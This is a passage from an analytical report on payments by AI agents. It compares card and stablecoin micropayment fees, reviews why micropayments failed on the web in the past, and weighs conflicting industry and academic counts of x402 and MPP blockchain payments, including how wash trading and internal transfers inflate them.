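| PayPal micropayment | 4.99% + 9 cents | 9.7 cents | $1.80 |
| Visa online debit, interchange only | 1.65% + 15 cents | 15.2 cents | $1.80 |
| American Express micro ticket, before processor's charge | 2% + 2 cents | 2.3 cents | $0.25 |
| FedNow transfer, price to banks | 4.5 cents | 4.5 cents | $0.45 |
| Gas on Base, usually paid by facilitator | 0.10–0.26 cents | 0.10–0.26 cents | 1.0–2.6 cents |
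| Coinbase's facilitator, after free allowance | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 1 cent |
| USDC through Stripe | 1.5% | 0.2 cents | 1 cent (Stripe's minimum) |

When an agent makes a 14-cent stablecoin payment from a Coinbase wallet to a seller that uses Stripe, the seller pays 0.2 cents and the buyer pays 0.5 cents for the signature. Together, these fees are about 5% of the price. The listed card fee would be about 40 times that total. Visa is therefore right that stablecoins cost less for payments of this size, even after counting the charges that gas figures leave out.

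Stablecoins lose their cost advantage on large purchases. If the buyer of the $300 flight paid PayPal's 1.8% rate for buying that amount of crypto and the airline paid Stripe's 1.5%, the total would be $9.90, more than the card fee. Li and colleagues describe a similar pattern in retail, where stablecoins often reduce the merchant's fees but shift other costs to users. Card fees also cover some protection if something goes wrong, which the stablecoin fees don't include.

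### Billing many calls together

Every comparison so far has assumed one payment per API call, but a seller that charges by the call can count the calls and send one bill.

If each call costs q and the seller bills n calls together, the card fee is r + F/(nq) of the total. For one-cent calls at Stripe's rate, the fee reaches the 10% ceiling on a $4.23 bill for 423 calls. It falls to 5.9% on a bill for 1,000 calls and 3.2% on a bill for 10,000.

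Individual stablecoin payments don't get cheaper in this way. Coinbase's facilitator charges a tenth of a cent for each one-cent call, or 10%, however many calls the agent makes. Without the free allowance, 10,000 calls cost $10 in facilitator fees, compared with $3.20 in card fees if a single payment covers them all. Above 423 calls, a single card payment is cheaper than paying the facilitator for each call.

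Grouping payments helps stablecoins even more. With Coinbase's batch settlement, one blockchain transaction can cover thousands of payments. Opening a deposit, collecting the money and refunding the remainder would take about three transactions, or 0.3 cents in facilitator fees. For 300 one-cent queries, those fees would be 0.1% of the total price, compared with 12.9% for a single card charge covering all 300.

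For an agent that keeps returning to the same seller, grouping charges therefore matters more than the choice between cards and stablecoins. Arguments for stablecoins usually compare them with a separate card charge for every call, but no sensible seller would bill that way, so a proper comparison would include grouped card bills. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by academic and industry researchers, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call on the crypto community to quantify its benefits for agent payments, not only show that such payments are feasible.

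Grouping has its own costs, and they depend on when the buyer pays.

**Prepaid balances.** The agent's owner buys credit, say $10, and the seller deducts one cent per query. The card fee is 59 cents. The seller takes almost no credit risk because it is paid up front, but the buyer has to trust the seller. If the agent makes 300 queries and never comes back, the owner has paid $10 for $3 worth of data, or 3.3 cents per query. The unused $7 is a far bigger loss than the card fee. The seller may refund it, but has some reason not to, since processors such as PayPal keep the original fee.

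With monthly invoices, the buyer pays for what it used, with no money tied up in advance, and the seller takes the credit risk. A card payment on a $100 invoice costs $3.20. PayPal charges only $1.00 if the customer pays from a bank account, less than the $1.50 Stripe charges for stablecoins. But if one customer in twenty fails to pay, the seller loses about 5% of its sales, which is more than any of these fees. Monthly invoicing is therefore acceptable for a company with a contract but poor for an unknown agent.

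**MPP sessions.** A session protects the seller as a prepaid balance would, but the owner gets the unused $7 back when it closes. Through Stripe, a seller can charge in steps smaller than a cent, as long as the final settlement is at least one cent.

If card networks offered sessions, card fees would still apply to the final amount, and there might also be a fee for the hold on the card. On some of its services, PayPal charges sellers 30 cents when they get approval for a card payment but never collect it, so the seller would lose 30 cents if an agent opened a session and bought nothing.

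Prepaid balances and invoices also require the buyer to sign up. Stripe notes that creating an account, choosing a plan and entering payment details usually require a person, which stops an agent partway through its task. With x402, the buyer needs no account, subscription or API key, according to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*.

Avoiding the sign-up can save more than the lower fees do. Suppose signing up takes a person five minutes, their time is worth $30 an hour, and each query costs one cent. The sign-up then costs $2.50. If the agent makes 10,000 queries, that adds only 2.5% to the cost. If it needs just one, the sign-up costs 250 times as much as the data.

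An agent can pay by card through MPP without signing up with the seller. But the fixed fee makes small card payments too expensive, so the seller has to group them, which requires knowing who the customer is. A stablecoin wallet also takes some effort to set up, but the owner does it once for all sellers.

A marketplace could solve part of this problem by holding one balance that an agent can spend with many sellers. It would group the buyer's payments and pay each seller its share. These payouts also have fees. PayPal charges 25 cents for each US payout made through its API, so a seller would need to earn $2.50 before the fee fell to 10% of the payout.

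Many sellers might wait a long time for that. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* reports that among the 624 x402 recipients in Coinbase's catalog that had ever received a payment on Base, the median had earned $3.96 in total. Even if all of that had come from one customer and been charged to a card in a single bill, the fee would have exceeded the 10% ceiling. Cheap individual payments do help sellers this small, but their revenue is still too low to sustain a business.

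### Did card fees stop micropayments on the web?

Visa and MPP's developers both blame fixed card fees for the failure of micropayments on the web. Both are promoting ways around those fees, so their explanation needs checking against the history.

The engineers who reserved the 402 status code did not specify how a server should state its price or how a browser should pay, so the code alone could not have made micropayments work. Even if card payments had been free, websites and browser makers would still have had to agree on those steps, which x402 and MPP now specify.

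Several companies in the 1990s built systems that avoided a card charge for each purchase. DigiCash developed digital coins that customers could withdraw from a bank and spend online. CyberCash offered a wallet for small purchases that people could fill from a bank account or card. Digital Equipment Corporation designed Millicent for prices below one cent. Customers bought Millicent tokens from a broker, and each seller could check its own tokens without contacting a bank. The broker combined many tiny purchases into a few ordinary payments, as a marketplace for agents might do now.

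None of these systems caught on. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998 and CyberCash in 2001, and Millicent never came into wide use. Their failure suggests that card fees weren't the only obstacle to small payments, but it doesn't prove that fees were unimportant. A new payment system has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, and people also had to install unfamiliar software to use these systems when most of the web was free.

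In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, argued that the trouble with small payments is the effort buyers spend deciding whether something is worth its price. He argued that better payment technology doesn't remove this effort. Buyers still can't be sure what they are getting before they buy it, and they still have to keep track of what they can afford.

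If a reader's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, then four seconds spent deciding whether to buy a one-cent article use two cents' worth of time, twice the article's price. Cutting the payment fee to zero would not reduce the time spent deciding.

Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, made a similar argument in *The Case Against Micropayments* (2000). He thought micropayment systems treated a purchase as worth charging for but too trivial to think about, whereas buyers would resent having to decide each time. He expected publishers to use subscriptions, bundles or outside funding such as advertising instead, and they mostly did.

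Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies communications pricing, reached the same conclusion in a 2003 paper with the same title. He drew on a long record of customers choosing flat prices over metered ones, even when metering would have cost them less. People like protection against a large bill, often overestimate how much they will use, and dislike watching a meter. When America Online replaced hourly charges with a flat monthly price in 1996, its customers spent much more time online.

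Sellers can earn more by bundling even if payments cost nothing. Suppose one reader values a news article at 8 cents and a recipe at 2 cents, while another reader values them the other way round. A publisher selling the two separately does best by charging 8 cents for each, and it earns 16 cents because each reader buys only one. If it sells both together for 10 cents, both readers buy and it earns 20 cents.

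Buyers will make small purchases when they want the product and paying is easy. Apple began selling songs for 99 cents in 2003 and sold a billion of them in under three years. At Stripe's current rate, charging a card separately for each song would cost about a third of the price, but a store that keeps its customers' card details can combine several songs into one charge. Still, people find it much easier to decide to pay 99 cents for a song they already want than one cent for a page they haven't read.

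Grouping payments also exposes the main weakness in Visa's explanation. Card fees can explain why readers didn't pay one cent at a time, but not why so few websites charged one cent per page and billed readers monthly. Fees were probably a real obstacle, but the history suggests that removing them would not have been enough.

### When an agent makes the decision

Agents may spare people the effort of deciding whether each small purchase is worth it. An owner can tell an agent to buy any relevant record for up to two cents and spend no more than $5 a day, and the agent can then make hundreds of purchases without anyone considering each one. If Szabo and Shirky were right that this effort is why micropayments failed, removing it is a bigger change than lower blockchain fees.

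The reply is good, but the agent's decisions also cost money. At MPP's example price for text from a language model, an agent that writes a few paragraphs of reasoning about whether to buy a one-cent record could spend more on the decision than on the record. A simple spending rule avoids this, but an agent that follows one will sometimes buy things it doesn't need. The price of text will probably fall, which would make careful decisions worthwhile for smaller purchases.

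The owner still has to set the budget, judge whether the purchases were useful and explain the bill. Odlyzko's point about flat prices may apply even more strongly here, because an agent can make thousands of purchases before anyone checks them. A spending limit prevents an unexpectedly large bill, but it may also stop the agent halfway through a job. Some owners will prefer a fixed price, such as $20 a month, so they don't have to worry about the bill.

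Sellers may be less willing to offer agents a flat price. Flat prices work when most customers use a service lightly, but software can use it around the clock. If a seller charges $20 for a plan expecting customers to make 2,000 calls a month, an agent that makes 50,000 could easily cost more to serve than it pays. Charging by use makes more sense for computing power and AI models, where each call costs the seller something, than it did for news articles.

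The buyers are different this time too. Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* expects the first demand to come from companies and software developers rather than people reading articles. Businesses have accepted metered prices for years. Cloud computing companies charge fractions of a cent for many services, and customers don't decide on each charge. So the failure of consumer micropayments in the 1990s is weaker evidence against agent payments than it appears.

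Cloud computing companies charge prices as low as a fraction of a cent, but they usually collect the money once a month, and most agents could pay their regular suppliers the same way. Paying for each call separately is most useful when an agent needs a little from many sellers and may never return to any of them. People seldom shop like that because it takes too much time and attention. An agent could do it easily if it can find the sellers and judge which are worth paying.

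## Industry counts of agent payments on blockchains

Blockchain payment records are public, which makes them a good way to check whether agents already shop like this. Several companies have counted the payments, and their totals for a single month in 2026 range from about $5,000 to $2.6 billion, mostly because they chose to count different things.

### What Visa and Artemis found

Between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, Visa and Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth about $15.0 million, mostly on Base, Solana and Polygon. For MPP, which launched in mid-March, they counted roughly 115,000 transactions worth about $25,000. These totals exclude payments that Artemis identified as tests or wash trading.

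These totals give the averages of 14 and 22 cents mentioned earlier, well above the fraction of a cent that Visa reports. Visa may have meant the median, the middle payment when all are ranked by size, though its article doesn't give one. A few large payments can raise the average far above the median. If 99 payments are half a cent each and one is $13.50, the average is about 14 cents and the median is half a cent.

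Other data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, puts the median payment in August at 0.6 cents on Base and one cent on Polygon. *Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's report for the trading firm Keyrock, puts the median between one and ten cents for 176 million x402 payments.

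Cuy Sheffield, Visa's head of crypto, later gave an adjusted x402 total of $19 million, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. About 4,000 wallets accounted for 90% of the spending, an average of roughly $4,300 each. The number of independent buyers is probably lower, because one company can run many wallets.

### How Artemis filters payments

Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, built the filter. According to *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article by Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, it flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money around a group of addresses. Artemis keeps the detailed rules private so that projects can't design their payments to avoid them. As a result, nobody outside Artemis can repeat the count.

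Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that Artemis's filter flagged an average of 64% of x402 transactions between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90% on the day with the highest share.

Four Pillars also found a case that shows how hard it is to identify genuine transactions. In the last two weeks of January, Artemis classified about 2.2 million transactions on Polygon as genuine, 62% of the x402 total. Four Pillars found about 2.1 million transactions in the records of Polygon's official facilitators, nearly all for exactly one cent and to the same address. Thirty new wallets made 92% of them. Each wallet paid about 3,800 times a day, around the clock, and all thirty slowed sharply around 1 February.

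The receiving address belongs to AIsa, a platform that charges agents per call for data from sites such as X. Four Pillars couldn't tell whether the wallets belonged to agents collecting data on a schedule, a company testing its system, or somebody inflating the numbers. Artemis must have counted most of these payments as real, since its "genuine" total for Polygon was at least as large as everything Four Pillars found.

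The same address also appears in Bitquery's data for August, when it received 5.7 million one-cent payments worth $57,115 in total. Bitquery says the money cycled between a few hundred paying addresses and a few dozen receiving ones, which makes ordinary sales a less likely explanation.

Artemis has also kept changing its filter, and some of its published figures are inconsistent. In the monthly series that CryptoSlate reported in May, adjusted transactions peaked at 4.85 million in December 2025. Twelve months at that peak would total 58 million, about half of the 109.6 million in Visa's article. The dollar figures from the two sources are much closer, so Visa's $15.0 million is probably more reliable than its transaction count. If CryptoSlate's counts are right, the average payment could be 26 cents or more.

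### Other counts

Harvey's report, which Keyrock wrote in conversation with Coinbase and Tempo, doesn't describe a filter in its main findings. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) uses data from TRM Labs, which traces crypto payments. Ishtiaque's *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (2026) reports a count of payments on Base by Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) has later figures from Artemis. The data company Dune published a total around the time of MPP's launch and explains its method in *Agentic Payments*. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) takes a cautious approach, counting only payments that x402intel can match to a seller in its catalog.

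| Source | Period | Blockchains | What it counts | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis, x402 | May 2025–21 April 2026 | Mainly Base, Solana, Polygon | Payments, minus tests and wash trading | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Visa and Artemis, MPP | Mid-March–21 April 2026 | Tempo | Same | 115,000 | $25,000 |
| Dune | Launch–March 2026 | Not stated | x402 transactions, no filter stated | About 144 million | About $35 million |
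| Sandmark, raw Artemis data | October 2025–July 2026 | Seven | All agent payments found | 215.6 million | $96.2 million |
| Sandmark, adjusted Artemis data | Same | Seven | Same, minus "gamed" payments | 144.6 million | $59.8 million |
| Levine, from x402.org | One 30-day period | Not stated | Protocol's own figure | Not given | $24 million |
| Levine, from the data firm Allium | Same | Not stated | Blockchain records | Not given | About $3 million |
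| Levine, from Artemis | Same | Not stated | Same, minus wash trading | Not given | $1.6 million |
| Harvey (Keyrock) | Launch to 2026 | Not stated | x402 payments, no filter stated | 176 million | $73 million |
| Hodge (TRM Labs), all | May 2025–September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | Settlements by known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge (TRM Labs), screened | Same | Same | Likely commerce | Not given | $25.6 million |
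| Bitquery | August 2026 | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum, Optimism | All USDC transfers by signed permission | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Ishtiaque (Chainalysis) | Mid-2025–September 2026 | Base | x402 transactions, no filter stated | 138.5 million | Not given |
| x402intel | 30 days to 12 October 2026 | Base | Payments matched to listed sellers | Not given | $32,900 |

### Why the totals differ

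Bitquery's total is the largest because it includes every USDC payment made with the kind of signed permission that x402 uses, which other services also use for other purposes. On Arbitrum, one contract that moves USDC between blockchains received 97.5% of the money, and its median payment was $749. Without that contract, the August total falls from $2.59 billion to $317 million. Much of the remainder doesn't come from agents either. It includes $87.4 million sent to a trading venue on Polygon, and $87.3 million on Ethereum, where the median payment was $72.

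Dune and TRM avoid most of this by starting from a list of known x402 facilitators, but the list may be incomplete. Bitquery found that 20 wallets submitted nine-tenths of Base's payments in August and that a single wallet had funded all 20. It couldn't identify the owner. The address publicly labeled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator submitted none of the payments. A list without those 20 wallets would omit most of the payments on Base.

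Different lists may also explain why TRM's total is much lower than the raw Artemis figure despite covering a longer period. Artemis recorded $41.0 million on Polygon in June and July. Without that amount, the Artemis total would be about $55 million, close to TRM's $52.7 million, so it probably explains most of the difference between the two totals.

Sandmark treats Polygon's growth as real payments by agents, though it suspects that a single automated system is behind much of it. Polygon handled a steady 224,000 to 248,000 payments a day in July. Bitquery's August data contain two large flows on Polygon: the one-cent cycle, at about 184,000 payments a day, and the trading venue, at about 61,000. Their sum, about 245,000, falls within July's range. This suggests that much of the "genuine" agent spending in July was people or bots moving money to trade. It isn't proof, because the months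 are different and the venue's August total is three times what Artemis recorded on all of Polygon in July.

The $24 million in Levine's comparison may be out of date. LCX, a crypto exchange, reported in July 2026 that the x402 homepage showed about 75 million transactions and $24 million for the previous 30 days. Levine's figures can't be for July, because Artemis's adjusted total for that month was $32.0 million, not $1.6 million. The homepage therefore seems to have shown the same $24 million for two different periods.

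The 75 million transactions don't fit 2026. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) reports 8.7 million transfers in the busiest week of the year through late August, and 30 days at that rate would total 37 million. The figure fits November 2025 much better, when one week had 20.1 million. So the gap between $24 million and $1.6 million is probably due more to an old number, and less to wash trading, than Levine suggests.

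Counts of MPP transactions, by contrast, understate agents' purchases, because an agent can make 300 purchases in a session and leave only the opening and closing transactions on the blockchain. Dune's dataset records settlements rather than purchases and leaves out MPP payments by card. Visa's 115,000 MPP transactions could therefore represent many more purchases. Counts of blockchain payments also leave out payments that agents make through prepaid accounts or monthly invoices, which are sensible ways for a company to pay a regular supplier.

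Most of these companies also have something to sell. Bitquery and Artemis sell blockchain data, TRM and Chainalysis sell monitoring, and Keyrock worked with two companies that run payment protocols. Hodge, for instance, ends by arguing that agents will need compliance tools. The companies have different interests but still report small sums for agents once they filter the data, which is reassuring.

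### Which payers are agents?

Removing wash trading leaves payments between separate parties, but an ordinary script can make those too. For example, payments from a ten-line script that buys a weather report every hour would look the same on the blockchain as an AI agent's.

TRM tried to separate the two. It started with the full $52.7 million and removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million of likely commerce. It then applied two tests to the payers.

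A payer passes the looser test if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either has paid more than one seller or appears in a public registry of agents under the ERC-8004 standard. By these tests, agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the likely commerce, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over some 16 months. TRM estimates the recent monthly value at only $5,000 to $11,000, which is in line with the stricter test.

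TRM assumes that an agent pays varying prices, but an agent that does one job might buy the same one-cent query all day, and TRM would wrongly classify it as a script. Registration is also a poor guide to how much agents pay. Sandmark reports that BNB Chain has 61.7% of all agents registered under ERC-8004, yet agent payments there came to $15 in July.

The definition determines whether the busiest payer in Bitquery's data is counted. This wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three every second, at 183,820 different prices. The payments averaged about 0.7 cents, so it spent around $92,000. It would pass TRM's looser test because its prices vary, but it would fail the stricter one, unless its owner had registered it, because it pays only one seller. The wallets in Polygon's one-cent cycle would fail both tests because their price never changes.

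Bitquery counts both flows as agent payments because software made them without a person approving each one. They make up 83% of the agent payments it found. Bitquery estimates the rest at about 2.2 million a month, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers, and considers this the true size of the market. At about a cent each, these payments would total a few tens of thousands of dollars a month.

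Bitquery found that Solana looked more like a market. On one day in August, Solana had more than 800,000 sponsored payments of a cent or less, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them. But Bitquery had no reliable way to identify x402 payments on Solana, so its sample includes spam. Artemis, which does try to identify x402 payments, flags 82% of Solana's transactions since October 2025 as gamed.

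### PING and the boom of late 2025

The first big rise in x402 payments, in late 2025, came mostly from traders rushing to get PING, a token on Base that was the first to be issued through x402, rather than from agents buying data. Cookie, a crypto writer, explains that a buyer paid about $1 through the protocol and, if the attempt succeeded, received 5,000 PING. When Cookie wrote, those tokens were worth about 18 times what they cost.

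Anyone who expected that return had good reason to send as many payments as possible, and didn't need an AI agent to do it. A wash-trading filter might not remove these payments, because the buyer paid real money to a separate issuer. They were genuine x402 payments, but they don't show whether agents want to buy data or computing time.

PING also affected the value of x402 payments more than their number, because one $1 purchase adds as much value as 100 one-cent queries. According to crypto.news, Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value sent through x402, though most payments are for pennies. Hodge likewise found that speculation dominated the volume in late 2025, alongside a burst of payments to one AI analysis service.

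Wash trading added to the boom. Copper's *Opening Bell* (2026), a newsletter from a company that stores crypto for institutions, examined $52 million of payments on Base and Solana. Payments that Base wallets made to themselves in November accounted for 44% of that total. Sandmark adds that facilitators were subsidizing payments to attract users and speculators were seeking rewards.

Most of the payments stopped when the rewards ended. According to Sandmark, the monthly number of transactions fell 96%, from a peak in December to 2.8 million in April. In February, Hoang (2026) reported in *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* that Shin had traced the fall mainly to infrastructure services, several of which had lost more than 80% of their activity. Shin concluded that "the demand really isn't here yet".

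Payments boomed and crashed on the same few blockchains, with no sign that settlement slowed in between. Coinbase's new facilitator fee may have contributed to the fall, but the main change was in how much people stood to gain from making payments. This pattern is hard to explain if settlement was holding payments back.

### Is use growing or shrinking?

In September 2026, the American Banker article *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported that x402 volume had fallen 93% during the year, a sign that the technology was developing faster than demand. A month later, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described steep growth using the Chainalysis report. Both accounts can be right because they use different measures.

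Adams's figure is a change in volume, while Chainalysis's headline figure is the cumulative number of payments on Base, which rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million. A cumulative total can't fall even if everyone stops paying, so the pace of growth is more informative. Chainalysis had earlier reported that the total passed 100 million after about three quarters and that growth slowed in early 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. If the first 100 million payments took nine months and the next 38.5 million took at least six, the average pace fell from about 11 million a month to about 6 million or less.

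The other series depend heavily on their start date and on whether they measure payments or dollars:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly transfers (Cryptopolitan) | 20.1 million, November 2025 | 8.7 million, August 2026 | Down 57% |
| Weekly transfers (Cryptopolitan) | Under 1 million, March 2026 | 8.7 million, August 2026 | Up more than eightfold |
| Weekly value (Cryptopolitan) | Just over $10 million, November 2025 | $367,950, August 2026 | Down 96% |
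| Adjusted monthly value (CryptoSlate, from Artemis) | $5.15 million, November 2025 | $1.19 million, May 2026 | Down 77% |
| Adjusted monthly value (Sandmark, from Artemis) | About $5 million, November 2025 | $32.0 million, July 2026 | Up about sixfold |

Adams's 93% figure is consistent with the fall in weekly value in Cryptopolitan's data. Only Artemis's series reached a new high in value, and Polygon accounts for almost all of that rise. Artemis recorded $29.0 million on Polygon in July, while Cryptopolitan's data show only $33,633 there in the week of 17 August, or about $150,000 a month at that rate. Base is a better guide to small payments for data, and Sandmark describes its monthly value as essentially flat since March, at $1.4 million to $2.2 million.

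The number of payments has recovered since the spring, but a few payers account for much of the recovery. The busy wallet on Base and the one-cent cycle on Polygon would together produce about 3 million payments a week. If Cryptopolitan's data include both, they made up about a third of the transfers in the busiest week of 2026 in that data.

Chainalysis's data on how people fund their wallets is better evidence of growth. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Among the active wallets that Chainalysis included in its measure of top-ups, about 90% received more money within a month, up from about 71% the year before. Grigera Naón reports this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work rather than one-off experiments.

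That is a reasonable reading of the first figure. Many people who bought PING probably used wallets they already had, while an 18-minute gap suggests that somebody set up the wallet to spend from it. Repeat deposits are weaker evidence, because a wallet in an automated payment loop also needs regular refills. TRM, which tried to count agents directly, found that their number rose in the spring, peaked mid-year and then fell, while the value of their payments stayed small.

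### What agents buy, and from whom

The identifiable purchases are mostly tools for software developers. Firecrawl charges one cent per query to collect text from websites, Browserbase sells web browser sessions that an agent can control, and Freepik sells image generation. Levine points out that all three also accept cards. They offer x402 so that a developer or an agent can try the service once without a subscription, which supports the argument that avoiding sign-up is a large part of x402's appeal.

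Some buyers are outside the software industry. Sales teams use agents to look up potential clients through StableEnrich, a Merit Systems product that combines data from providers such as Apollo, Google Maps and Whitepages and charges a few cents per request. Levine also paid 47 cents through x402 for the data in the article. According to Grigera Naón, agents also pay for computing power, help from a more capable AI model and security checks on code.

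Copper found that the ten apps featured on x402scan, a public tracker, had received only $444,000 from 24.8 million payments, or about 1.8 cents per payment. Copper says use of Virtuals Protocol, BlockRun and Cluster Protocol has grown steadily through 2026, with no sign that these services are paying themselves.

x402intel matched just $32,900 of payments on Base to its catalog of sellers in the 30 days to 12 October. The money came from 5,620 buyers, so they spent about $6 each. Another tracker put total facilitator volume at $1.24 million. The unmatched money isn't necessarily fake, since x402intel's catalog doesn't cover every seller, but it does mean that nobody has publicly tied most of the spending to a product.

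Bitquery found that the median address receiving payments on Base in August took in $2.50 that month. Of the roughly 80,600 addresses that received a payment in July, fewer than 6% received one in August. Among the roughly 1,300 with at least ten payments in July, about three-quarters were still receiving payments a month later. There seems to be a core of real sellers, but it is much smaller than the headline numbers.

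Harvey reports that 76% of x402 payments are under 30 cents and takes this as evidence that cards can't serve agents. Cards would be a poor way to make those payments, but these counts don't show that agents mainly want to make tiny payments. A seller with a $20 product can already take cards, so it has less reason to adopt x402, and its card sales to agents wouldn't appear in the data.

### Do agents choose the fastest and cheapest blockchains?

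If slow settlement and high fees were limiting agent payments, the fastest blockchains with the lowest fees should attract the most payments. Sandmark's figures allow a rough test of this. Sandmark argues that delays of a few seconds or fees of a few cents are too much for software that makes thousands of payments a day, and it ranks blockchains by cost, speed and performance under heavy use.

Avalanche ranked first and Solana second. Base and Polygon ranked near the bottom, yet they handled 73.3% of all agent transactions. According to Sandmark, an agent paying ten cents for data gains almost nothing from saving a fraction of a cent in fees, so it uses whichever blockchain its wallet and developer tools are set up for. Polygon has also been refunding transaction fees to facilitators through a $1 million program, which probably attracted some of its payments.

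All of these blockchains are already far cheaper than a card for a payment of a few cents, so the ranking can't show whether agents would use x402 if each payment cost 30 cents, though they almost certainly wouldn't. It suggests that fees are now low enough and settlement fast enough that developers care more about convenience than about further improvements in either.

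## Academic studies of who is paying whom

Payment counts don't show whether the buyer and the seller are different people. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (July 2026), Shengchen Ling of City University of Hong Kong and three colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. About 85% of the payments either had no real counterparty or moved money within a group of linked wallets.

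### How the researchers found the payers

Nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402, so the researchers counted a USDC transfer only if the payer had authorized it with a signature and a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. They took their list of 30 facilitators from two trackers, which agreed on 29 of them.

Without the list, the dollar total rises to $772.1 million, mostly because of 57,356 transfers above $1,000. The number of payments rises by only 3%. Counting all the USDC sent by every address that ever submitted a signed payment would give $42.3 billion, because some of those addresses also handle trading and company funds.

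Such a list can go out of date quickly. The unidentified wallets that Bitquery found submitting most of Base's payments were active in August, two months after this study's period ended.

Because the facilitator submits the payment, its address appears as the sender. To find the real payer, the researchers looked up the signing wallet, which the USDC contract records. They found 491,587 paying wallets and 116,781 receiving ones, but one person can own thousands of wallets.

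### How they grouped the wallets

Investigators of fake trading usually look for machine-like timing, identical amounts and many wallets funded from the same source, but legitimate agents can show all three. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent per API call sends the same amount all day, and a company with 300 agents may fund all their wallets from one account. The researchers instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group.

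Suppose one address sends $50 to each of 300 wallets, and all 300 pay the same seller. The researchers link the funder, the wallets and the seller if the funder sends money to almost nobody else. They don't link people who withdrew money from the same exchange, such as Binance, because an exchange funds many unrelated wallets. They also link batches of wallets whose addresses have the same unlikely ending, since somebody must have generated those on purpose.

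They then put each payment in one of three classes:

| Class | Test | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or none of the money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer has no known group | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

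Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. Self-payments total about $23 million. Copper's figures for that month imply the same total, which gives this part of the result some outside support.

The other fictitious payments came from four closed groups, which moved $779,489 internally and sent no money out. The "fictitious" label is less certain for these groups because a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. But the groups made only about 1% of all payments, so relabeling them would barely change the overall result.

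### The lnpay wallets

The largest internal group centers on lnpay, a payment service that advertises in Coinbase's catalog of x402 sellers. It accounts for 23% of all the payments in the study. The money moved as follows:

1. One address put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each.
2. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address, averaging 1.3 cents, and none to an outside seller.
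3. The receiving address took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it, or 98.3%, back to the address that had funded the wallets.

If no other money came in, the original $10,000 circulated through the group about 42 times. The researchers call this group internal rather than fictitious because $6,917 didn't return. At the gas costs estimated earlier, facilitators would have spent roughly $33,000 to $82,000 processing these payments, many times the amount that left the group.

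One possible explanation is that somebody wanted to make x402 look heavily used. Public trackers rank services by their number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite the same figure. Facilitators were also paying the gas fees, so whoever sent the payments didn't have to.

But the payments could also come from a real business. The operator calls the service the AIsa Payment Gateway on its page, and this is apparently the same AIsa whose Polygon address received millions of one-cent payments. A company like this can hold wallets for its customers' agents and fund them from its own account. When an agent buys data, the money goes to the company's receiving address, and the company uses it to refill the wallets. The customers might pay the company by card or from a prepaid balance, and those payments would not appear on the blockchain.

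The researchers accept that they can't tell these cases apart, and they make no claim about anyone's intentions. They argue that internal payments still aren't evidence of adoption, just as entries in Stripe's own ledger don't count as new merchants. This seems right for settlement, because the blockchain was recording a company moving its own money around. If the customers were real, though, there was demand for tiny purchases.

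The result doesn't depend on lnpay alone. In another large group, 70% of the paying wallets made their first payment on the same day. In a third, the receiving address funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later. If every group linked only by a shared funder consisted of independent buyers, the share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%. Leaving out lnpay's payments would lower it to 62%.

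### How much of the demand was independent?

The researchers put independent demand between $187,861 and $20.3 million over the 280 days. The upper figure counts everything they couldn't prove fictitious, and it falls to $12.8 million without the internal payments. The lower figure, about $20,000 a month, is the part of that $12.8 million that reached a seller in Coinbase's catalog.

Catalog sellers received $13.3 million altogether, so about 99% of their x402 income came from payments that the researchers classed as fictitious or internal.

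The top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom because the blockchain records who received the money but not what they sold. A payment to an address outside the catalog could have bought data from a private service or moved someone's savings between two wallets. The $12.8 million probably also includes purchases of the PING token, which were independent but had nothing to do with agents needing data.

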